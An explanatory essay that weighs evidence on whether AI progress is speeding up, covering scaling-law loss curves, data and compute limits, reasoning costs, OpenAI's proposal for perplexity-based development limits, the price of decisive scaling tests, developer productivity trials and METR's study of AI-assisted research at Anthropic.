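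The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord fears. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. He also relays a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one. Two models that predict the whole file equally well, each with a total loss of 910, would have losses of 0.91 and 1.01 per token.

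In that example the newer model looks worse than it is, so an uncorrected tokenizer switch could have hidden progress after GPT-4 and made the early years look too flat. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. A change in the training data might explain it, because if OpenAI began training on more code, its models would get better at predicting a codebase without improving as much at other things.

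### Data, chips and power

Under the scaling law, a shortage of text would reduce the return on extra compute. With 100 times the compute used for the 700-billion-parameter model in the first table, which was trained on 14 trillion tokens, a developer could lower the loss by 0.061 by increasing both model size and data. If there were no more text, all the extra compute would have to go into a larger model, and the loss would fall by only 0.030. The data limit would roughly halve the gain from that step and cut the gains from later steps by a larger proportion.

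Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The largest model in the table would need almost half of that stock, and the next step would need more than four times the full stock.

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME in 2024 that high-quality data was particularly scarce in reasoning and mathematics. He expected developers to need new innovations at every tenfold increase in scale, but he did not expect overall progress to slow. One such innovation is synthetic data, which models generate. Obsolete reports that, according to OpenAI employees and other researchers who spoke to The Information, synthetic data at first made new models resemble the old ones. For mathematics and code, programs can check the answers, so developers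 can at least discard synthetic data that is wrong.

Amodei argued in 2024 that people had predicted such limits at every stage of scaling and had been wrong each time. Two years later, the AI100 panel still counted data as a constraint. OpenAI's figures show that the loss was falling quickly in the first year of Epoch's range, but only on code, where it is unusually easy to get more good data.

Chips and power limit compute more directly. In late 2024, Sevilla told TIME that a model 100 times the scale of GPT-4 would need up to a million GPUs. At the time, one of the largest known clusters, Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000 and had reportedly taken only three months to build. Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times that of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electric power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip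 supply and then data.

Compute may be scarcer in the next few years than it was in the past few. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers and modems. A compute overhang is a similar store of unused capacity, and progress can be very fast while it lasts. Rising prices could be a sign that this capacity is running out. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute might be rising, as it should if algorithms are improving faster than the supply of chips. Better algorithms make each chip worth more, so a rising price can accompany either rapid progress or a shortage that will slow it.

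### The cost of longer reasoning

If longer reasoning explains most recent gains, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more on each task. Ord argues that the cost of using AI is rising exponentially, and that some models' hourly costs are now close to those of people.

Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour, and each new model handles tasks eight times as long as the previous model could but costs 32 times as much per task.

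| Model | Length of task | Cost of task | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | $10 | $10 |
| Second | 8 hours | $320 | $40 |
| Third | 64 hours | $10,240 | $160 |

On a chart of time horizons, the third model is a huge advance. An employer would still be better off hiring the person.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent models. A comment on it suggests comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of the horizon. If the cost of a task and its length both double every four months, an hour of work costs the same as before, and developers can continue for as long as customers have longer jobs to hand over. If the cost doubles every two months while the length still doubles every four, the price of an hour of work doubles every four months, and AI eventually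 becomes more expensive than people.

Another test is how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Spending more on each answer can't produce these falls, so they are good evidence that the technology itself is improving.

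Ord could still be right about the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues agree that much of the progress in benchmark scores required more expensive models. Setting a new record keeps getting more expensive, even though the cost of matching an old one falls. Because of that fall, a high initial price mostly just delays practical use. If a model first completes some task at 100 times what a person would charge, it becomes competitive in two years if the price falls tenfold each year, and in just under three if it falls fivefold. But if each new record starts at a higher multiple of the human price, benchmark scores will get further ahead of practical use.

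Epoch AI measured an acceleration driven by reasoning models, which were trained with more reinforcement learning and also gave longer answers, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much each change contributed. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same budget per task. Any remaining gain would come from a better model or cheaper hardware, and setting the budget in compute instead of dollars would rule out cheaper hardware.

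Gains from reinforcement learning may also be hard to repeat. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in horizons will slow from roughly tenfold a year back towards the threefold a year seen before 2024.

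The forum writer nostalgebraist sees signs of a one-off gain in the ECI. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report on Anthropic, he points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when its rate roughly doubled too. He asks why this isn't the same boost from reasoning models, arriving later at a second company. According to Kahn, METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The data are sparse, but a feedback loop from that use of AI would give a reason to expect another doubling, whereas a delayed boost from reasoning models would not.

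### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to support a proposal for limiting the pace of AI development. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Such a predictor is equivalent to a compressor, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. By that measure, OpenAI's test text took about 1.3 bits per token with GPT-4 and 1.1 with the model with a loss of 0.76.

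Pachocki's evidence is that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. Free Press Journal lists fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve important ones. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, with a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

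He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model from the same number of operations.

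Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect gains from reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

For a limit on development, the most serious of these problems is that loss doesn't register reasoning. A company could stop just short of the agreed loss and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's base models hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which shows how much that can achieve. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to cover everything that happens after pretraining, and Pachocki hasn't said what they would be.

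Low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between models. Suppose, for example, that each question has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 45%, so it picks the wrong answer every time, and its average loss is 0.80. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on four questions out of five and 1% on the fifth. It is right 80% of the time, but its average loss is higher, at about 1.0, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. This matters less for a series of similar models, in which lower loss and greater ability have usually gone together.

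The E in the scaling law is the lowest loss a model can reach, and its value is unknown. If it is 0.6 on OpenAI's text, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that can still be removed. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach this floor, and these smaller drops to bring larger leaps in intelligence. That may be right, but then people who think progress is slowing and people who don't could both cite a flattening curve as support. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to estimate the floor beforehand and name the abilities it expects at each level of loss, but it says it doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

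The proposal also lacks practical details. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. It adds that Microsoft's AI chief objected that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

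Perplexity could still help measure progress without any such agreement. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores too. He thinks it's fine if outsiders can't compare companies at first, because the change in scores within one family of models matters most. If each company tested its successive base models on the same text and also published their training compute, outsiders could check whether larger training runs still lower the loss as much as the scaling law predicts.

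## What a decisive experiment costs

The cleanest test of whether scaling still works would be to train a larger model with old methods, which would cost several billion dollars. A company that spends that much on a model wants the best one it can get, so it changes its methods between one large run and the next, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from scale.

### A clean test of scaling

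A training recipe is everything about a run except its scale: the network design, the mix of data, the tokenizer and the rules for choosing settings. A clean test would hold the recipe fixed.

1. The developer trains models at three sizes, each with ten times the compute of the last. The third matches the largest run so far.
2. It fits a scaling law to the three and publishes a predicted loss for a fourth model, ten times larger again, with a margin of error and a forecast of task scores.
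3. It trains the fourth model and tests all four straight after pretraining, on the same unseen text and the same tasks.
4. It gives all four the same reinforcement learning and tests them again.

The fourth model's loss shows whether the law still holds for this recipe, and its scores show whether lower loss still improves ability as much as before. The last step checks whether a better base model still helps after reinforcement learning.

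The forecast's margin of error has to be very narrow. With DeepMind's original constants, increasing compute from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the predicted loss from 1.780 to 1.754, or 1.5%. If the forecast could be off by 3%, we couldn't tell from the result whether the extra compute had lowered the loss at all.

A developer may also be unable to hold the recipe fixed. The fourth model needs about three times as much text as the third, and a developer who doesn't have enough would have to repeat old text or generate more, which changes the recipe.

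### The price of the training runs

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a rent of $2 an hour, a run of that size costs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

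350 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $700 million

The run ten times larger would cost about $7 billion. The two smallest runs would add only about $76 million together, and the whole test would cost about $7.7 billion.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million. The estimate assumes higher chip utilization, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are vague. The cost works out to about $2 per chip-hour, which was a fair price until early 2026 but is now low.

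| Assumption changed | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 billion | $7 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $2.10 to $2.70 an hour (contracts, April 2026) | $0.7 to $0.9 billion | $7 to $9 billion |
| $3 an hour (near the market rate, August 2026) | $1.0 billion | $10 billion |
| $4.50 an hour (one provider's list price, October 2026) | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
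| Chips working at 15% to 35% of their peak | $0.8 to $1.9 billion | $8 to $19 billion |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which also lists H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April. The August rate is from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and the list price, charged by the cloud company Nebius, is from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The last row uses a range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Those companies' chips had slower connections than H100s, so the range is probably too pessimistic for an American laboratory.

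None of these figures include the experiments that come before a large run. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about one dollar for every nine spent on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. A fixed training recipe needs less exploration, but a recipe that works at one size can still fail at a larger one.

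Even with 100,000 chips, the run at Grok 4's scale takes about five months and the run ten times larger takes four years.

The largest training runs have probably also grown since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of November 2026 used around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so some company may already have nearly completed the tenfold step, in private and with a different recipe. Another tenfold step from there would cost about $60 billion at $2 an hour.

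### The price of testing the models

Running a benchmark is cheap by comparison. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a ranking of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 an attempt, but costs varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one pass through the leaderboard's 50 programming problems typically cost $163 and at most $1,600. The most expensive pass through GAIA, a test of research with web search, cost $2,829.

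Most of these figures are for one attempt per task, which is too few to support a claim about pace. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of 7 points from chance. A slowdown claim compares the gain from a first model to a second with the gain from the second to a third, so its standard error is 17 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes 75 attempts at every task by every model. For the programming problems, this would cost about $37,000 at the typical price and $360,000 at the highest.

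Evaluators can't always save money by reusing old results, because the test software keeps changing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three measurement errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them. On another benchmark, a legitimate correction to the grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. To compare models fairly over time, evaluators would have to rerun the older ones with the new software, if those models are still available.

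Paying people to attempt tasks costs more than running agents on them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to time the tasks in METR's first suite. At $150 an hour, the rate that The Decoder says METR assumed in another study, those hours would cost about $380,000. Many of them produced no usable measurement, because only successful attempts count and people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The expense helps explain why METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its next suite and estimated most of the others.

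Longer tasks would cost much more. Detecting a halving of the growth rate over 14 months, as in the earlier example, requires tasks of about 136 hours. Six attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $2.4 million, and perhaps half of the attempts would succeed.

Writing the tasks adds to the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took 30 hours to design and build. They also paid 24 experts and gave every attempt up to 40 chip-hours. New tasks are a recurring expense because models master the old ones. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that its work on measuring capabilities could use about $5 million in 2026. That is less than 1% of the price of one training run at Grok 4's scale.

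Testing AI on unsolved problems requires no human baseline, but most of the money goes to failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000.

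Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and its total rose to five solved problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the total for all attempts was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt would usually have failed. A company that announced only the five solutions and the price of the successful attempts would make the work look dozens of times cheaper than it was.

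*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, also reports that the price of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark grew between threefold and eighteenfold a year, even though the price of reaching any fixed score fell. At those rates, a test that costs $1,000 today would cost between $9,000 and $324,000 in two years. The range is rough because it rests on only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark, but the researchers already describe newer, longer tests as prohibitively expensive for academics.

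An evaluator who can't keep up with rising test costs may measure a slowdown caused by their own limited budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models offering the best score for their price, scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond improved about half as fast with the cost of the test held fixed. Among just the seven models that set record scores, adjusting for price made no difference. A fixed budget works for measuring value for money, but it can't show that the best available models have stopped improving.

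### Cheaper substitutes

| Substitute | Main saving | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs, extrapolated upwards | Thousands of times less compute | Direct evidence at the frontier |
| Comparison of existing public models | No training | Control over data and methods |
| Ablations on open models | One change tested at small scale | Assurance that the effect lasts at larger scale |
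| Fewer test tasks | 44% to 70% of the tasks | The size of the gaps between models |

Small training runs can predict the loss of larger ones very well. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, trained a series of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest one's final loss. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. That run took 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $140,000 under the assumptions above. Grok 4's training run used 5,000 times as much compute.

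Marin repeated the exercise with a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced that the model's loss was lower than the registered forecast of 2.252. A lower loss is better, but a forecast that is too pessimistic is still wrong. A registered test needs a margin on both sides of the forecast, because otherwise a law that always predicts too high a loss will seem to pass.

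The accuracy of a prediction depends heavily on the formula used. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to the cheaper runs in a large collection and used them to predict the 112 most expensive. A new formula was off by 0.6% on average. DeepMind's formula was off by 3.47% on runs with a near-ideal balance of data and model size, which developers would most want to predict. The expected gain from the tenfold step above is only 1.5%, so a 0.6% error would make the gain hard to measure precisely, and a 3.47% error would hide it.

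Fitting the wrong formula can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested a curve that left out the loss no model can remove. The curve predicted a loss 0.5 too low for the largest model in a public series, so a healthy run would have looked like a failure of scaling. Adding the missing term cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6%.

Researchers disagree about how small the runs can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, but only with careful tuning, and recommends caution in extrapolating them. Task scores are harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and tasks on which larger models do worse. Small runs can therefore test whether the law holds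 at affordable sizes, but not reliably whether lower loss still brings ability at the frontier.

Comparing existing models avoids the cost of training new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 results to estimate the score that the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute. Repeating this for successive periods shows whether the same compute now buys a higher score, but not why, because newer models also have different data and further training. The method also requires knowing each model's compute, which leading companies often keep secret.

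An ablation changes or removes one part of a recipe and keeps the rest the same, so it is better at finding causes. *DataDecide* (2025) varied the training data and measured how often results from small models identified the data that worked best at a larger size. For the same compute, eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking the options at one small size. Such a ranking is useful for choosing data, but it can stay the same while the gains from scale shrink.

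Testing on fewer tasks has the same weakness. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, since very easy and very hard tasks reveal little about how agents differ. The rankings remained accurate, with correlations of 0.90 or more under the best selection methods, but predictions of the scores got much worse when the agents differed from those used to choose the tasks. The smaller set is good enough to check whether a new model beats the old one, but testing a claim about acceleration requires the full set because it involves comparing the sizes of gains.

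### When a test is worth its price

A test is worth paying for if it could change a decision, and if the better decision is worth more than the test:

value of a test = chance that it changes the decision × average gain when it does

Suppose a company is about to spend $7 billion on a training run ten times larger than its last. It thinks there is a 70% chance that scaling will hold and the model will bring in $10 billion, and a 30% chance that scaling will fail and it will bring in $2 billion. The expected profit is 0.7 × $3 billion − 0.3 × $5 billion, or $0.6 billion, so without a test the company should go ahead.

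It could first pay $700 million for a clean run at the present size. Suppose that run would give a warning 80% of the time if scaling is going to fail and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a warning is then 31%: 24% for a correct one and 7% for a false one. Cancelling saves $5 billion if the warning is correct and forgoes $3 billion if it is false, so cancelling after a warning gains about $3.2 billion on average. The test is therefore worth 0.31 × $3.2 billion, or about $1 billion, which is about $300 million more than it costs.

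A set of small runs costing $8 million might give a warning only 50% of the time if scaling is going to fail and 20% of the time if it isn't. By the same calculation, the set is worth $330 million, or about $320 million after subtracting its cost. That is slightly more than the cleaner test leaves after its own cost, even though the small runs are far less reliable. These figures are all invented, but they show why a sensible company might never run the cleaner test.

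The answer also depends on how sure the company already is. If it were 95% confident that scaling would hold, it should go ahead even after a warning from the large test, because most warnings would be false. The test would then be worth nothing to the company, though the result might still interest others.

Outsiders usually have much less at stake. If a test has a 5% chance of changing a charity's plans, and the change would make its spending $2 million more valuable, the test is worth $100,000 to the charity. That would pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's original runs twice over, but not for METR's human baselines. Many investors, charities and governments could use the same result, and together they might value it at more than it costs. But each would rather let someone else pay, so a government or a group of funders would probably have to organise the test.

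### Who can run the tests and who can publish them

Only a few companies have enough chips for the full test, and they decide what to publish. Publishing could frighten investors if the result is bad, or help competitors decide where to spend if it is good. Outside evaluators with access, such as METR at Anthropic, can see more than the public but depend on the company's cooperation. Projects such as Marin can publish everything, but their experiments are much smaller.

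The published record is also selective. Epoch AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same bias could affect training runs, because a company can choose not to release a disappointing model. The lack of a public test is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Going public can force a company to disclose some information. Denain and Wu could make their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies reported their spending on research compute when they went public. Denain and Wu hoped for similar figures from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic if those companies also went public.

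Outsiders should first ask for the results of runs that companies have already paid for. A developer could record its predicted loss before a large run, then publish the forecast, the actual loss and the compute used after releasing the model. To keep the forecast private until then, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast before the run, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the forecast. This would require almost no extra compute. The test wouldn't be as clean as one using a fixed training recipe, but a series of forecasts that proved too optimistic would be much better evidence of a scaling slowdown than another disappointing product.

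Outsiders spending their own money can do more by testing models than by training them. A few hundred thousand dollars is enough to run several generations of public models many times on the same fresh tasks, at more than one budget per task. That would test whether public models are improving more slowly, but not whether scale or something else was responsible for any slowdown.

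## Evidence from paid work and from inside the laboratories

Benchmarks can't show whether better models speed up ordinary work, or whether AI is speeding up AI research. To study ordinary work, researchers time people doing their jobs and count what they produce. Studying the effect on AI research requires data that only the AI companies have.

### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on ordinary work, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly chose whether AI could be used on each one. When AI was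 allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill couldn't explain the result.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

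The developers were slower with AI, but after finishing they still believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also had far more information about their projects than any model did, so the result may not apply to beginners or to unfamiliar code. The trial covered only one generation of models, so it measured AI's effect on the developers' speed at one point in time, not how quickly that effect was changing.

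METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had also taken part in the first. The results it reported in February 2026 differed from those of the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but both estimates suggest a benefit.

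The real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The developers' reluctance shows that they valued the tools more than before, but the first trial is a good reason not to treat that as proof that the tools made them faster.

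A trial that compared the newest model with a year-old one would avoid much of this problem, since nobody would have to work without AI. It would also test pace more directly, because it would measure what a year of progress in the models adds to people's work.

### More code, but much less growth in finished software

Counts of output cover far more people than a trial can, but they make it harder to establish what caused a change. In July 2026, He et al. reported that pull requests were at 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, so the count measures how many changes developers submit, not how large or useful those changes are.

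In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

Much of the extra code may not be worth releasing, but the gap could be this large even if all the code were good. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). If testing, review and decisions about what to build take as long as before, the number of releases rises by 30%. Downloads also depend on demand, and people don't need twice as many apps when developers write twice as much code.

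A small rise in releases is evidence against the claim that AI can already do the whole job, because a model that people trusted to test, review and plan software would remove the bottleneck. But these lags provide little evidence about whether models are getting better at coding.

The effect on claims about pace depends on whether the lag is growing. If firms take 18 months to change how they work, the software they released in September 2026 reflects the models of March 2025. If the lag stays at 18 months, output will follow the same path as capability, only later. A gap between coding activity and finished software that kept widening for several years, especially at firms that adopted AI early, would be much better evidence for claim 4, that the gains don't reach users.

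### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team studied the company's data on training compute, staffing, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to thezvi, Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

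METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and unpublished data, and is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff who worked on the project share this view, though some disagree. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for one.

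The size of the effect depends on how the benchmarks are analysed and on the scale used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's range as 1.1 to 2.9, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Lewis objects that Epoch's index isn't an interval scale. If the same is true of AECI, the change of pace in October 2025 could be real, but no one could say that progress had doubled.

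### Why unreleased models change the result

Anthropic had several models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2 (finished training in July 2026), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports an AECI score of 178.6 for Model 4, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, the best public models it names.

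Without the unreleased models, the data fit another explanation almost as well, which is that Mythos's much larger training run produced a one-off jump over Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic's own figures gave this explanation some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller class, scored only 1 point above it.

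Later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. If Mythos was only a jump, the best model six months later should still be about 6 points above the old trend line. If the rate also doubled, the gap should have grown by another 6.8 points, to nearly 13. Few public models are late enough to separate the two cases, but unreleased models extend the series. These rule out a jump with no later change in slope, according to thezvi, though a jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible.

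dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test this and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. The philosopher Toby Ord also allows for a jump and gets about 1.4, as reported by Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models, no separate jump | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
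| AECI, with a jump at Mythos, dprkay | 1.63 |
| AECI, with a jump at Mythos, Ord | about 1.4 |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The unreleased models add less information than their number suggests. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. He thinks they are versions of the same pretrained models. At the current 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress. Much of the evidence from the unreleased models therefore comes from Model 4, and a single model's score can be high by luck.

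Public releases can also make progress look slower than it is if a company waits longer and longer to release its models. A constant delay would shift every point on a chart of release dates without changing the slope. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June.

New models also explain part of the difference between METR's estimate of 1.9 and those in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents released with its models. The card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. The September card for Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5, according to thezvi, which is consistent with METR's figure.

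METR contributed to the September card, but with much less evidence. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It called the evaluation preliminary. Such tests measure what a model can do, while the November assessment could also use the company's records of the pace of its research.

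### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but steady growth in compute would not explain an acceleration. If compute had been growing fivefold a year all along, it would have contributed as much to progress before October 2025 as after. METR's statement covers only training compute, so faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments or for running Claude as a research assistant could still be a cause.

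METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Human researchers still run the process and mainly use Claude as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

The public can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. According to Rodriguez's account of the rest, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. Researchers also gave examples of AI helping them, such as finding promising directions by giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which worked.

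Rodriguez also points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence. If those causes produced most of the initial change, we can infer little about Claude's contribution from its timing. It would be more informative to know whether the teams that used Claude most sped up most. METR's data may have included this, since it covered surveys by team and which staff were credited with progress.

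### Reasons to doubt the estimate

METR thinks it might be overestimating the acceleration, partly because AECI focuses on easily checked tasks and messier work may have sped up less. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that real research tasks lag behind benchmarks, because, as Naam notes, Anthropic hasn't released data of the same detail and quality. If Anthropic did, outsiders could check whether the length of real tasks that Claude completes had also started growing faster in October 2025.

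The index could also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores aren't rising much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems. An index made of benchmarks with a maximum score can miss such gains.

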